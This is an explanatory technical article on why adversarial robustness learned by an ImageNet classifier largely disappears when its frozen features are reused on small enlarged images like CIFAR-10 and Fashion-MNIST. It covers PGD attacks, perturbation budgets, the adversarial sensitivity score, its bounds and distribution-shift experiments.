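# Why adversarial robustness can vanish when an ImageNet model is transferred to small images

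## Robust networks, transfer and image resizing

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a machine-learning model err. In image recognition, the change is often too faint for a person to notice, but it can make a network that labelled the original photograph correctly mistake a pig for an airliner. Researchers can train networks to resist such changes, at least up to a stated size. This training takes a lot of computation, so one way to avoid repeating it is to train a network once on a large general collection of photographs and then reuse it on smaller problems, which is called transfer learning.

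A network's adversarial robustness does not always carry over when the network is reused on new images. In *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022) took a network trained to resist perturbations on ImageNet, the standard large collection of labelled photographs, and reused it on two collections of very small images. Under attack, it classified 16% of the images correctly in one collection and none in the other. The researchers thought the likely cause was distribution shift, a difference between the images a network learned from and the images it later receives. Other explanations are possible, because the small images differ from ImageNet's in more than one respect and also enter the network differently.

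### Attacks, budgets and robust training

An image enters a network as a long list of numbers. Each pixel of a colour image has a red, a green and a blue value, usually an integer from 0 to 255, which software then divides by 255. Hence the odd-looking fractions in this literature: a change of 8/255 is eight steps of an ordinary 8-bit pixel value. (Some papers drop the denominator and write 8.)

An attacker adds a perturbation δ to an image x and may choose any δ whose size is at most ε, the perturbation budget. Size is commonly measured by either the L∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single value, or the L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. For example, in an image of four values, one perturbation might raise every value by 2 steps of 1/255, and another might raise a single value by 4 steps. Both have an L2 norm of 4 steps, but their L∞ norms are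 2 and 4 steps. An attacker with an L2 budget of 4/255 may therefore use either, while one with an L∞ budget of 2/255 may use only the first. An L∞ budget limits each value separately and lets the attacker change all of them at once, whereas an L2 budget limits the total change. This difference matters when resizing changes the number of pixels.

In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) trained ImageNet networks against L2 budgets from 0.01 to 5 and L∞ budgets from 0.5/255 to 8/255. Because the two norms measure perturbations differently, a reader cannot tell from the budgets alone whether an L2 network or an L∞ network faced the harder attack.

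How does an attacker find a damaging δ? The usual method is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the standard. It starts from the network's loss L, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value, which gives the direction in which to move each value to make the loss rise. Every value then moves by a fixed small amount α in its own bad direction. If this carries a value outside the budget, the attacker pulls it back to the nearest allowed one (the "projection"), and the cycle repeats, often about twenty times. For an L∞ budget one step is

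xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

where θ stands for the network's weights, y for the correct label and Π for the pulling back.

PGD can miss the worst perturbation. To see how often that might happen, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different points but with very similar losses, and the researchers conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. The result is decent evidence for this but doesn't prove it. Robust accuracy, the share of test images still classified correctly under a stated attack and budget, is therefore always an upper estimate, because a stronger attack at the same budget can only lower it.

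Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss small. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the average worst-case loss small:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

In practice, each step of adversarial training attacks the current batch of images and then updates the weights on the perturbed versions. Danskin's theorem, a result from convex optimisation, justifies taking the gradient at the worst-case input. Neural networks do not meet the theorem's conditions, but the method works on them anyway. The inner attack makes training slower, often by an order of magnitude according to Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2019) in *Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning*. Salman and colleagues kept the attack to three steps for their ImageNet networks. Shafahi and colleagues compared two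 networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures, with an L∞ budget of 8/255. The ordinary network had 95% accuracy on clean images and 0% under attack, while the adversarially trained one had 87% and 46%.

### Three ways to reuse a network

A classifier consists of a representation followed by a final linear layer. The representation is a function g that turns an image into a vector of features. The linear layer is a matrix W with one row per class. The classifier computes the scores f(x) = W g(x) and predicts the class with the highest score. In a ResNet-50, a common image network, g(x) has 2,048 entries, so for ten classes W has 20,480 weights, compared with tens of millions in g.

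Splitting the network into features g(x) and a linear layer with weights W matters for robustness because the linear layer receives only g(x). A perturbation that leaves g(x) unchanged therefore cannot change the prediction, whatever W is. Otherwise, the damage depends on W and on how far the perturbation moves g(x).

Transfer replaces W because the new problem has new classes. Linear probing freezes g and trains only the new W, so the new model can inherit any robustness in the representation. Full fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights and updates all of them, including those of g. Salman and colleagues call these methods "fixed-feature" and "full-network" transfer. Fine-tuning usually gives better accuracy on clean images, but it can overwrite whatever made g robust.

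A third method is linear probing followed by fine-tuning. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) argued for it in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* by analysing how fine-tuning changes features. When fine-tuning starts with a random W, the errors are large, and gradient descent reduces them partly by changing g. They showed that in a simplified linear network, these updates change g only along directions that occur in the new training images. Features along any direction orthogonal to all of those images stay the same, and W is fitted to the part that changed. Linear probing first avoids much of this, because once W already works, there is little error left for gradient descent to reduce by changing g. In their experiments, the features changed 10 to 100 times less than under plain fine-tuning. They studied accuracy on unfamiliar images with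 no attacker present, so their results do not establish that the method protects against adversarial perturbations.

Two differences in method can make studies hard to compare. First, a network described as "frozen" sometimes still changes slightly. Salman and colleagues fixed the weights of g but let its batch-normalisation statistics, running averages that rescale the signals inside the network, adapt to the new images. Second, some studies use adversarial training on the new problem. *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning* (2023) studies versions of linear probing and fine-tuning that use perturbed images, so the measured robustness can combine what the network inherited with what it learned from the new training. Shafahi and colleagues trained on clean images only, which is the better test of what transfer preserves because any robustness in the result had to come from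 the source network.

### The image collections

The version of ImageNet that nearly everyone uses has 1,000 classes and about 1.2 million training photographs. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) say in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* that the photographs come from Flickr and other search engines. The classes are mostly objects, and some are very specific, including 120 dog breeds. The photographs come in many sizes, and researchers resize them to 224 or 256 pixels a side before use.

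CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 also contain colour images of everyday things, but each image is only 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 numbers. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* lists 60,000 images in each dataset, divided into ten classes in CIFAR-10 (such as airplane, bird, cat and truck) and a hundred in CIFAR-100.

Fashion-MNIST images look less like ordinary photographs. Xiao, Rasul and Vollgraf (2017) built the dataset from 70,000 product photographs on the website of Zalando, a clothing retailer. They shrank thumbnails of 51 × 73 pixels by skipping rows and columns, sharpened the outlines, inverted the brightness and discarded the colour. The inversion turns the studio background from nearly white (253 out of 255) to nearly black. They also left out white garments, which had too little contrast with the background. An ImageNet network expects three colour channels, so researchers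 usually copy the single grey channel into all three.

The Intel Image collection, by contrast, consists of colour photographs of natural and urban scenes in six categories, including forest, glacier and street. Paul's *Natural Scenes' Classification System (An Intel Challenge)* gives their size as 150 pixels a side.

| Collection | Native size (pixels) | Colour | Classes | Enlargement per side to reach 256 |
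|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | varies | yes | 1,000 | none needed as a rule |
| CIFAR-10 | 32 × 32 | yes | 10 | 8 times |
| CIFAR-100 | 32 × 32 | yes | 100 | 8 times |
| Fashion-MNIST | 28 × 28 | no | 10 | about 9 times |
| Intel Image | 150 × 150 | yes | 6 | 1.7 times |

### What enlargement does to an image

Most modern image networks accept inputs of various sizes, but people enlarge CIFAR images because the network learned its filters on ImageNet photographs at 224 or 256 pixels, and features learned at that scale tend to work best near it. Shafahi and colleagues enlarged CIFAR images to 224 pixels a side, and Nern and colleagues to 256. Salman and colleagues enlarged them to 256 and, at test time, cropped to the central 224, which removes two of the original pixels from every edge.

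Enlarging an image from 32 × 32 to 256 × 256 pixels replaces each original pixel with 64 new ones. Nearest-neighbour resizing turns every original pixel into an 8 × 8 block of equal pixels, so the picture looks like a mosaic. Bilinear interpolation gives each new pixel a weighted average of the four closest original pixels, with more weight on the nearer ones. If two neighbouring pixels in a row have the values 100 and 180, and the rows above and below are the same, nearest-neighbour resizing produces eight pixels at 100 followed by eight at 180. Bilinear interpolation, in its common form, produces a ramp of 105, 115, 125 and so on up to 175 between the two original pixel centres, which makes the enlarged picture look out of focus.

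Neither method adds detail. A 256 × 256 colour image has 196,608 values, but an enlarged CIFAR picture is still a fixed function of the original 3,072, so such pictures make up a tiny fraction of the possible images at that size. In a real photograph, a filter in the network's first layer, 7 × 7 pixels in a ResNet, can cover a patch of fur or the edge of a leaf. On an enlarged CIFAR picture, the same filter spans less than one original pixel and covers only flat colour, a plain step between colours or a gradual change.

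It is not always clear which resizing method a study used. Nern and colleagues do not name theirs, but they write of "constant pixel blocks" after resizing, which fits nearest-neighbour copying.

### What changes in such a transfer

Moving from ImageNet to CIFAR-10 changes both the task and the images. The task changes because the network learned features for distinguishing a thousand classes, which may or may not suit ten different ones. Nern and colleagues treat this separately from distribution shift, which is a change in the images regardless of their labels. The images can differ in colour, contrast, background and amount of fine texture. This shift is mild for CIFAR-10 and extreme for Fashion-MNIST.

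Another factor, the input size relative to the native resolution, is harder to classify. An image enlarged eightfold per side lacks the fine detail of a native image that size, so in one sense the lost robustness can be attributed to distribution shift. But if the attack comes after the resizing, enlargement also gives the attacker 64 times as many values to alter, regardless of what the images look like. Calling both effects distribution shift obscures the more interesting possibility that the extra values contribute to the loss.

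Some experiments partly separate the effects of task, resolution and image source. Shafahi and colleagues split CIFAR-100 at random into two sets of fifty classes and transferred from one to the other, which changes the task but not the resolution or source of the images. Salman and colleagues shrank larger photographs to 32 × 32 and enlarged them again, which removes detail without changing the subjects or classes. *CINIC-10* includes ImageNet photographs reduced to CIFAR's size, and *Adversarial Training Reduces Information and Improves Transferability* (2020) reports that their pixel statistics are very similar to those of CIFAR-10. This hints that an image's source matters less than how it is later processed, but pixel statistics are a coarse measure, and image sets that match on them can still differ in ways that affect a network.

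Intel Image gives a rougher check. Its scene categories are further from ImageNet's mostly object-based classes than CIFAR-10's cats and trucks are, but its images are ordinary photographs that need little enlargement. If new classes were enough to destroy robustness, robustness should fall at least as much on Intel Image as on CIFAR-10. The question is whether the look of the images, the enlargement or the new classes removes the robustness.

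## How the loss is measured and how large it is

The figures of 16% and 0% under attack come from a larger experiment with two source networks. Besides the ImageNet network, Nern and colleagues used one trained to resist attacks on CIFAR-100. They froze both networks and trained new linear layers for CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST and Intel Image, giving six classifiers to attack. The CIFAR-100 network serves as a comparison because it takes 32 × 32 pixel images, so small images need little or no enlargement.

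### Two source networks, six classifiers

Nern and colleagues took both networks from *RobustBench*, a library by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues that ranks robust networks by attacking them all in the same way and offers them for download. Both are WideResNets, which are ResNets with extra channels in their layers. The CIFAR-100 network (a WideResNet-34-10) has about 46 million weights. Addepalli, Jain and colleagues trained it for *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* (2022), using a mixture of simple and complex alterations to the training images. The ImageNet network (a WideResNet-50-2) has about 66 million weights and comes from Salman and colleagues.

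Both networks perform reasonably well on their original tasks. Croce and colleagues test with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that usually finds more errors than PGD alone. The CIFAR-100 network correctly classifies 68.75% of clean images and 31.85% under attack with an L∞ budget of 8/255. The ImageNet network correctly classifies 68.46% of clean images and 38.14% under attack with a budget of 4/255.

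Nern and colleagues trained the new linear layers without adversarial attacks, so any robustness in the six classifiers came from the frozen representations. They enlarged every image to 256 × 256 pixels for the ImageNet network and used 32 × 32 for the CIFAR-100 network. The smaller size leaves CIFAR-10 images unchanged and shrinks Intel Image photographs to about a fifth of their width.

Nern and colleagues attacked the networks using L∞ PGD with 20 steps, each 0.7 times the budget. They chose this setting because it disturbed the representations most. The budget was 8/255 for the CIFAR-100 network and 1/255 for the ImageNet network.

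| Source network and budget | New images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Share of clean accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | CIFAR-10 | 70.9% | 42.2% | 60% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | Fashion-MNIST | 84% | 56.2% | 67% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | Intel Image | 78.5% | 56.8% | 72% |
| ImageNet, 1/255 | CIFAR-10 | 92% | 16% | 17% |
| ImageNet, 1/255 | Fashion-MNIST | 87% | 0% | 0% |
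| ImageNet, 1/255 | Intel Image | 91.2% | 85.3% | 94% |

The ImageNet network lost about six percentage points of accuracy on Intel Image and all of its accuracy on Fashion-MNIST. Fashion-MNIST has ten equally common classes, so a program that ignored the picture and always answered "sneaker" would be right 10% of the time, even under attack. The network's 16% on CIFAR-10 is only slightly better than a constant answer.

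The loss did not show up in clean accuracy. Without an attack, the ImageNet network was more accurate than the CIFAR-100 network on all three datasets, and its accuracy was almost the same on CIFAR-10 and Intel Image. Salman and colleagues had already found that, with a frozen ResNet-50, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 78.16% with ordinary ImageNet training to 93.35% with adversarial ImageNet training at 4/255. The representation therefore contains the information a linear layer needs to tell the ten classes apart, but that information becomes unreliable under attack.

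### How far the percentages can be trusted

The two halves of the table use different budgets, so 42.2% and 16% on CIFAR-10 come from different tests. Shafahi and colleagues note a general reason for giving ImageNet networks a smaller L∞ budget, which is that they cannot withstand budgets as large as CIFAR networks can. Their own robust ImageNet network had 59% clean accuracy and roughly 27% under attack at 5/255. Nern and colleagues instead cite the constant pixel blocks in enlarged images, which implies that their attacker alters the image after resizing.

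Neither L∞ nor L2 is obviously the right norm for comparing the two attack budgets. In L∞ terms, the ImageNet network faced an attack one eighth the size. In L2 terms, the largest allowed attacks on a CIFAR-10 image are equal, because the enlarged image has 64 times as many values, which raises the L2 limit by a factor of 8, the square root of 64.

It is safer to compare the ImageNet network's own results with one another. All three of its classifiers were tested at 1/255, which seems to be a quarter of the budget used to train the network. Among the L∞ versions of this architecture that Salman and colleagues trained, the one for 4/255 has a clean ImageNet accuracy of 68.41%, almost the same as the 68.46% listed in the library that Nern and colleagues used. The versions for 2/255 and 8/255 have accuracies of 72.35% and 60.82%, so the network is unlikely to be either of those. It therefore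 failed on Fashion-MNIST against perturbations far smaller than those it was trained to resist.

A second worry is that the attack may be too weak, which would make the measured robust accuracy too high. In a small example from Croce and colleagues, a robust CIFAR-10 network still classified 58% of 50 images correctly under PGD, and two of the AutoAttack methods brought that down to 52%. The gap may be wider for the CIFAR-100 network. Nern and colleagues measured 46.8% robust accuracy at 8/255 after fitting a new linear layer to it on CIFAR-100, while Croce and colleagues report 31.85% for the original classifier at the same budget. Some of that difference could come from the new layer, but some probably comes from the attack.

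If so, the robust accuracies in the upper half of the table are too high, perhaps by ten points or more, and the CIFAR-100 network is less robust than it looks. A stronger attack could not raise the ImageNet network's 16% and 0%, though. It could lower the 85.3% on Intel Image, but that figure would have to drop by almost 70 points to match the one on CIFAR-10. The network keeps 38% accuracy on ImageNet itself under AutoAttack at four times the budget, so a drop that large is unlikely.

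### A score for the representation

Robust accuracy is a property of a finished classifier, so it mixes the representation g with the linear layer W. To examine g by itself, Nern and colleagues use the adversarial sensitivity score, or AS score. For n images x₁, …, xₙ it is

AS = (1/n) Σᵢ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ‖g(xᵢ + δ) − g(xᵢ)‖₂

For each image, the attacker looks for the allowed perturbation that moves the feature vector as far as possible, and the score is the average of these distances over all images. If the worst perturbation of an image moves a two-number feature vector from (3, 1) to (3.6, 1.8), that image contributes a distance of √(0.6² + 0.8²) = 1.

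In practice, Nern and colleagues run PGD again, but this time to increase the squared distance between the network's features before and after the image is perturbed, instead of the classification loss. This second attack needs no labels or linear layer, so anyone with a pretrained network and some unlabelled images can calculate the score before deciding whether to transfer the network.

The scores for the ImageNet network, at 1/255, were:

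- 1.27 on ImageNet
- 2.75 on Intel Image
- 15.7 on CIFAR-10
- 53.2 on Fashion-MNIST

The same perturbation budget moves the features about twelve times as far for an enlarged CIFAR-10 image as for an ImageNet photograph, and about 42 times as far for an enlarged Fashion-MNIST image. The CIFAR-100 network's scores at 8/255 were much more even: 1.0 on CIFAR-100, 0.98 on CIFAR-10, 1.05 on Intel Image and 2.11 on Fashion-MNIST.

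These numbers show that the ImageNet network's representation was already unsteady on the small images before anyone trained the new linear layers. The classifier's fragility therefore did not come from an unlucky choice of those layers.

### From moving features to a higher loss

Nern and colleagues also prove, in their Lemma 1, that the AS score limits how much an attack can raise the loss.

The loss here is cross-entropy, the usual one for classification. For scores f and correct class y it is

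ℓ(f, y) = −f_y + log Σⱼ exp(fⱼ)

which equals minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives the correct class. A loss of 0.22 corresponds to a probability of about 80%, and a loss of 4.36 to about 1.3%. Spreading the probability evenly over ten classes gives 2.30.

Suppose that an attack changes every score by at most m. The term −f_y then changes by at most m. The logarithm also changes by at most m, because raising all the scores by m raises it by exactly m, and lowering them all by m lowers it by the same amount. The loss therefore changes by at most 2m:

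|ℓ(a, y) − ℓ(b, y)| ≤ 2 · maxⱼ |aⱼ − bⱼ|

Mathematicians call a function with such a limit Lipschitz, and the 2 is its Lipschitz constant. (Nern and colleagues reach the same constant by a slightly longer route, through Jensen's inequality.)

The next step connects the scores to the features. The score of class j is the product Wⱼ · g(x), where Wⱼ is the j-th row of W. When the features move by Δg = g(x + δ) − g(x), this score moves by Wⱼ · Δg. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that a product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths, so

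|Wⱼ · Δg| ≤ ‖Wⱼ‖₂ · ‖Δg‖₂

No score can move further than the length of the longest row times ‖Δg‖₂. Nern and colleagues write L∞(W) for the length of the longest row. Putting the two inequalities together, an attack on one image raises the loss by at most 2 · L∞(W) · ‖Δg‖₂. The perturbation that does most harm to the loss need not be the one that moves the features furthest, but it cannot move them further than the maximum. Replacing ‖Δg‖₂ by that maximum and averaging over the images gives

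(average loss under attack − average clean loss) / (2 · L∞(W)) ≤ AS

This holds for the images used to measure both sides. To extend it to unseen images from the same source, Nern and colleagues add a term for sampling error. The term follows from Hoeffding's inequality and is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of images. For 10,000 images and 95% confidence, it is about 1.4% of the largest possible loss.

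*How Adversarial Robustness Transfers from Pre-training to Downstream Tasks* (Nern and Sharma, 2022), an earlier and purely theoretical version, had a far weaker constant. It had an expression in place of the 2 that grows with the number of classes and with the exponentials of the scores. For ten classes, this expression is about 63 even when every score is zero.

The ImageNet network on CIFAR-10 shows how the inequality works with real numbers. The average loss was 0.22 on clean images and 4.36 under attack, a rise of 4.14. The longest row of W had a length of about 1.9. The left side is then 4.14 / (2 × 1.9), or about 1.1, and the AS score on the right is 15.7. The inequality holds with a lot of room to spare. The same calculation for all six classifiers gives:

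| Source network | New images | Rise in loss under attack | Length of longest row of W | Left side | AS score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.73 | 4.4 | 0.08 | 0.98 |
| CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST | 0.80 | 4.6 | 0.09 | 2.11 |
| CIFAR-100 | Intel Image | 0.47 | 3.1 | 0.08 | 1.05 |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 4.14 | 1.9 | 1.1 | 15.7 |
| ImageNet | Fashion-MNIST | 9.40 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 53.2 |
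| ImageNet | Intel Image | 0.14 | 1.4 | 0.05 | 2.75 |

The AS score exceeds the left side by a factor of at least 12 in every row, and by about 55 for the ImageNet network on Intel Image. A large gap is expected because the derivation assumes the worst case, in which both parts of the loss change as much as they can and the features move exactly along a row of W. In reality, most directions of movement don't affect the prediction. The ImageNet network has 2,048 features, but a prediction among ten classes depends only on differences between scores, which involve at most nine independent directions in the feature space. Movement at right angles to all nine leaves the prediction unchanged but still counts fully towards the AS score.

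The bound in Lemma 1 is loose. On Intel Image, where the robustness survived, it allows the loss to rise by 2 × 1.4 × 2.75, or about 7.7, which would ruin the classifier. The actual rise was 0.14. The lemma therefore does not guarantee the successful transfer. It also doesn't show that the failures had to happen, because an upper limit on damage doesn't prove that damage occurs. The lemma gives a reason to look at the AS score, but the evidence that the score predicts anything is empirical.

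Nern and colleagues tested the same inequality on a different problem, estimating properties of simple shapes in 64 × 64 grey images. They took a network trained to estimate a shape's orientation and fitted linear layers for scale, orientation and the two coordinates of its position. After adversarial training, the AS score was 2.29 and the left side ranged from 0.02 to 0.10. After ordinary training, the score was about ten times higher, at 23.80, and the left side ranged from 1.20 to 3.32. The inequality again held loosely in every case.

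### A guarantee for single images

The second result, Theorem 2, concerns predictions rather than losses. Suppose the classifier assigns class y to an image x. No perturbation within the budget can change the prediction if

min over j ≠ y of (f(x)_y − f(x)ⱼ) / ‖W_y − Wⱼ‖₂ ≥ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖₂

The numerator on the left is the margin, the lead of the winning class over a rival. Dividing by ‖W_y − Wⱼ‖₂ turns that lead into a distance in the feature space, from g(x) to the boundary where the two classes tie. The theorem thus says that a prediction is safe if the features cannot move as far as the nearest boundary. (Strictly, an image whose features could just reach the boundary might end in a tie.)

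In a simple example, a classifier has two features and two classes, and each feature is the score of one class. An image with features (3, 1) is assigned to the first class with a margin of 2. The rows of the weight matrix W are (1, 0) and (0, 1), their difference has length √2, and the distance to the boundary is 2/√2, about 1.41. A perturbation that moves the features by (−1, 1) covers that distance and produces a tie at (2, 2). A perturbation that moves them by (5, 5) covers about 7.07 but leaves the predicted class unchanged, because both scores rise equally. Moving the features by less than the distance to the boundary is sufficient for safety but not necessary.

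For the CIFAR-100 network, 13.4% of CIFAR-10 images, 10.1% of Fashion-MNIST images and 26.3% of Intel Image photographs met the condition. For the ImageNet network, the shares were 0.1%, 0% and 56.2%, respectively. Every image that met the condition withstood the attack, and so did many that didn't meet it. Under the CIFAR-100 network, 42.2% of CIFAR-10 images withstood the attack, about three times as many as the theorem covers.

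These shares are not strict certificates, because the theorem requires the true maximum on its right side and PGD gives an estimate that may be too low. Some images may therefore pass the test without meeting the theorem's condition. The shares also vary somewhat within the paper. Elsewhere, for the same network and budget, Nern and colleagues report 11.3%, 4.6% and 27.1%, with the Fashion-MNIST figure less than half as large. But so few CIFAR-10 images qualify under the ImageNet network that this doesn't affect the conclusion.

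Nern and colleagues suspected that images meeting the condition would withstand stronger attacks, so they tested the CIFAR-100 network with larger attack budgets. At 16/255, robust accuracy was 18.4% on CIFAR-10, 28.5% on Fashion-MNIST and 31.4% on Intel Image. At 24/255, it was 6.6%, 13.1% and 13.4%. They take the accuracies at 16/255 as a sign that most of the images that met the condition at 8/255 withstood the stronger attack, because the accuracies are higher than the shares of images that met it. This is plausible, since those images start far from any boundary, but the totals alone do not show that they were the ones still classified correctly.

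### What a high score can reveal

The AS score depends on the scale of the features. Multiplying every feature by ten and dividing every weight in W by ten leaves the classifier's predictions unchanged but makes its score ten times as high. The ImageNet network's score of 2.75 on Intel Image and the CIFAR-100 network's 1.05 therefore do not indicate which network is steadier on that dataset. Nern and colleagues mostly compare scores within a network, which is sounder, but the score is still not divided by the length of the feature vectors, which could be longer for some kinds of image than for others.

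A partial remedy is to multiply the score by 2 · L∞(W), because rescaling the features doesn't change this product. The product is the largest rise in loss possible under Lemma 1. Using the values in the table above, it is between 6 and 9 for three of the classifiers: the CIFAR-100 network on CIFAR-10 and on Intel Image, and the ImageNet network on Intel Image. It is about 19 for the CIFAR-100 network on Fashion-MNIST, 58 for the ImageNet network on CIFAR-10 and 215 for the ImageNet network on Fashion-MNIST. The two collapses still have much higher values than the other cases, so the scale of the features does not explain their high scores.

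The score is much less useful for fine distinctions. Among the CIFAR-100 network's classifiers, the one for CIFAR-10 had the lowest score but kept the smallest share of its clean accuracy. The one for Fashion-MNIST kept a larger share despite having double the score. The score does not measure clean margins, which differ between datasets. Estimates of the score also vary. For the CIFAR-100 network on unaltered CIFAR-100 images, Nern and colleagues report 1.0 in one place and 0.835 in another. A twelvefold increase is still informative, but a difference of 20% probably isn't. Six transfers are also very few to base a general rule on, and the score describes a frozen representation, so fine-tuning makes it out of date.

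*Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning* offers a different predictor, the accuracy of an ordinary linear probe on clean images relative to that of fine-tuning. It correlates at 0.896 with the robustness of adversarial linear probing, also relative to fine-tuning. In those experiments, adversarial linear probing was the most robust method on Caltech256, a collection of object photographs, but far less robust than the others on CIFAR-10. This resembles the ImageNet network's contrast between Intel Image and CIFAR-10, even though the linear layer here was trained on perturbed images.

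The gap in clean accuracy between linear probing and fine-tuning correctly orders the failures that Nern and colleagues found for the ImageNet network. Linear probing trailed fine-tuning by 2.7 points on Intel Image, about 6 on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on Fashion-MNIST. But the gap is misleading when the ImageNet network is compared with the CIFAR-100 network, whose probe trailed by 23 points on CIFAR-10 yet kept far more robustness. The comparison is imperfect, because Nern and colleagues trained their probes without attacks. Still, the AS score handles this case better, and it needs no labels.

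Neither predictor identifies a cause. In the experiment with simple shapes, the network with ordinary training had an AS score of 23.80, and an untrained network with random weights had 29.25. The trained network's representation was unsteady because of what it had learned, which can't explain the other score because the untrained network had learned nothing. With an L2 budget, the trained network had the higher score, 3.15 against 1.69, so even the ranking of two representations can depend on which perturbations the attacker may use.

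Nern and colleagues offer distribution shift as one explanation for a high score. In their supporting experiments, noise and blur raise the score, and a smaller input size lowers it, though not back to normal. The formula alone does not identify the cause, because the score depends on the images x, the set of perturbations δ that the budget allows, and the representation g. Each of these could contribute to a score of 15.7.

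## First explanation: the new images differ from the pretraining images

Adversarial training covers only perturbations of the training images, so it does not directly limit how the representation g reacts to perturbations of other kinds of images. New photographs from the same source usually resemble the training images closely enough for some robustness to carry over, but an image of a grey handbag on a black background may be too different.

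Nern and colleagues attribute the ImageNet network's loss of robustness to distribution shift, which includes both the small images' appearance and the effects of enlarging them. Testing the effect of appearance alone requires images that look different from the pretraining images but are the same size.

### Noise and blur at a fixed size

Nern and colleagues ran such a test on the CIFAR-100 network. They corrupted CIFAR-100 images with Gaussian noise or zoom blur at levels 1, 2 and 5 of a standard five-level scale, and fitted a new linear layer for each version. The image size of 32 × 32 pixels and the classes stayed the same. Gaussian noise adds a random number to every pixel value. Zoom blur averages copies of an image at growing magnifications, up to 1.26 times at the strongest setting, which smears details near the edge over about four pixels.

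| CIFAR-100 images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Share of clean accuracy kept | AS score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 67.3% | 46.8% | 70% | 0.835 |
| Noise, level 1 | 66.5% | 44.5% | 67% | 0.892 |
| Noise, level 2 | 65.3% | 43.3% | 66% | 0.915 |
| Noise, level 5 | 63.6% | 40.9% | 64% | 0.949 |
| Blur, level 1 | 65.4% | 41.2% | 63% | 1.001 |
| Blur, level 2 | 65.7% | 40.3% | 61% | 1.031 |
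| Blur, level 5 | 63.9% | 35.5% | 56% | 1.195 |

Every corruption reduced robust accuracy and raised the AS score. The score also correctly ranks all seven versions by the share of clean accuracy that remains under attack. This is good evidence that appearance affects transferred robustness when the number of pixels stays the same.

Blur hurt robustness more than noise did. At the strongest level, clean accuracy was almost the same with either one, but blur lowered robust accuracy by 11 points and noise lowered it by 6. Enlarged CIFAR-10 images also lack fine detail, so the blurred images are more like the ones the ImageNet network was given.

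Still, these effects are small next to the collapse. The strongest blur raised the AS score by 43%, whereas the ImageNet network's score was about twelve times higher on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet. Enlarging a picture eightfold changes it far more than blurring it over a few pixels, and the test doesn't show what a bigger change would do. *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023) warns that a model's advantage under one shift may not hold when the same shift becomes only slightly stronger, so a mild trend is a poor basis for predictions in either direction. Nern and colleagues report the test only for the network whose robustness transferred well, not for the ImageNet network.

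### Larger losses on familiar classes

Other experiments found much larger losses even when the classes stayed the same. *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested 706 robust networks on altered or newly collected images of the classes they had learned. The alterations included fifteen kinds of corruption at five strengths. Robust accuracy fell by an average of 18 points for CIFAR-10 networks trained with an L∞ budget and 27 points for ImageNet networks.

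The loss of robust accuracy depended greatly on how the images were changed. For the CIFAR-10 networks, it averaged 9 points under Gaussian noise, 30 under fog and 32 under reduced contrast. It also varied between networks, and a change in appearance alone can apparently remove most of an unusually vulnerable network's robustness. A network trained with a method called HAT lost 46 points under Gaussian noise. The HAT network in the main ranking had 60.9% robust accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, so a loss of that size would leave it with about 15%, close to the ImageNet network's 16% after transfer.

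ImageNet networks did especially badly on foggy images. Among the networks Li and colleagues tested, those with ten points more robust accuracy on ordinary photographs had only about one point more on foggy ones. Robustness gained on ImageNet can therefore almost fail to carry over even to full-sized photographs of the same classes, which strongly supports distribution shift as an explanation.

Unlike a transfer, the tests by Li and colleagues left each classifier unchanged, whereas Nern and colleagues fitted a new linear layer to the corrupted images. Such a layer can adapt to fog or noise, so some of the losses that Li and colleagues measured might shrink if their networks got one. Robust accuracy also falls whenever clean accuracy does, because an image that the network misclassifies without an attack still counts as an error under attack.

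*Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) provides more recent figures for a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. The network was adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 at 32 × 32 pixels. Its robust accuracy was 43.6% on the CIFAR-10 test set, but only 25.1% on CIFAR-10.1, an independently collected test set for the same classes. On the ImageNet part of CINIC-10, which contains photographs reduced to 32 × 32 pixels, it was 22.5%.

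Clean accuracy fell less steeply, from 85% on CIFAR-10 to 73% on CIFAR-10.1 and 61% on CINIC-10. On CIFAR-10.1, the network lost 14% of its clean accuracy but 43% of its robust accuracy. Although the CINIC-10 images have pixel statistics much like CIFAR-10's, robust accuracy on them was about half as high.

### New classes at the same resolution

A transfer usually involves new classes as well as images that look different. Shafahi and colleagues used their split of CIFAR-100 to estimate the effect of new classes. They adversarially trained a network on half of the classes, then fitted a new linear layer for each half. Clean accuracy was 64.96% on the fifty classes the network had already learned and 58.48% on the other fifty. Robust accuracy at 8/255 was 25.16% and 15.86%, respectively.

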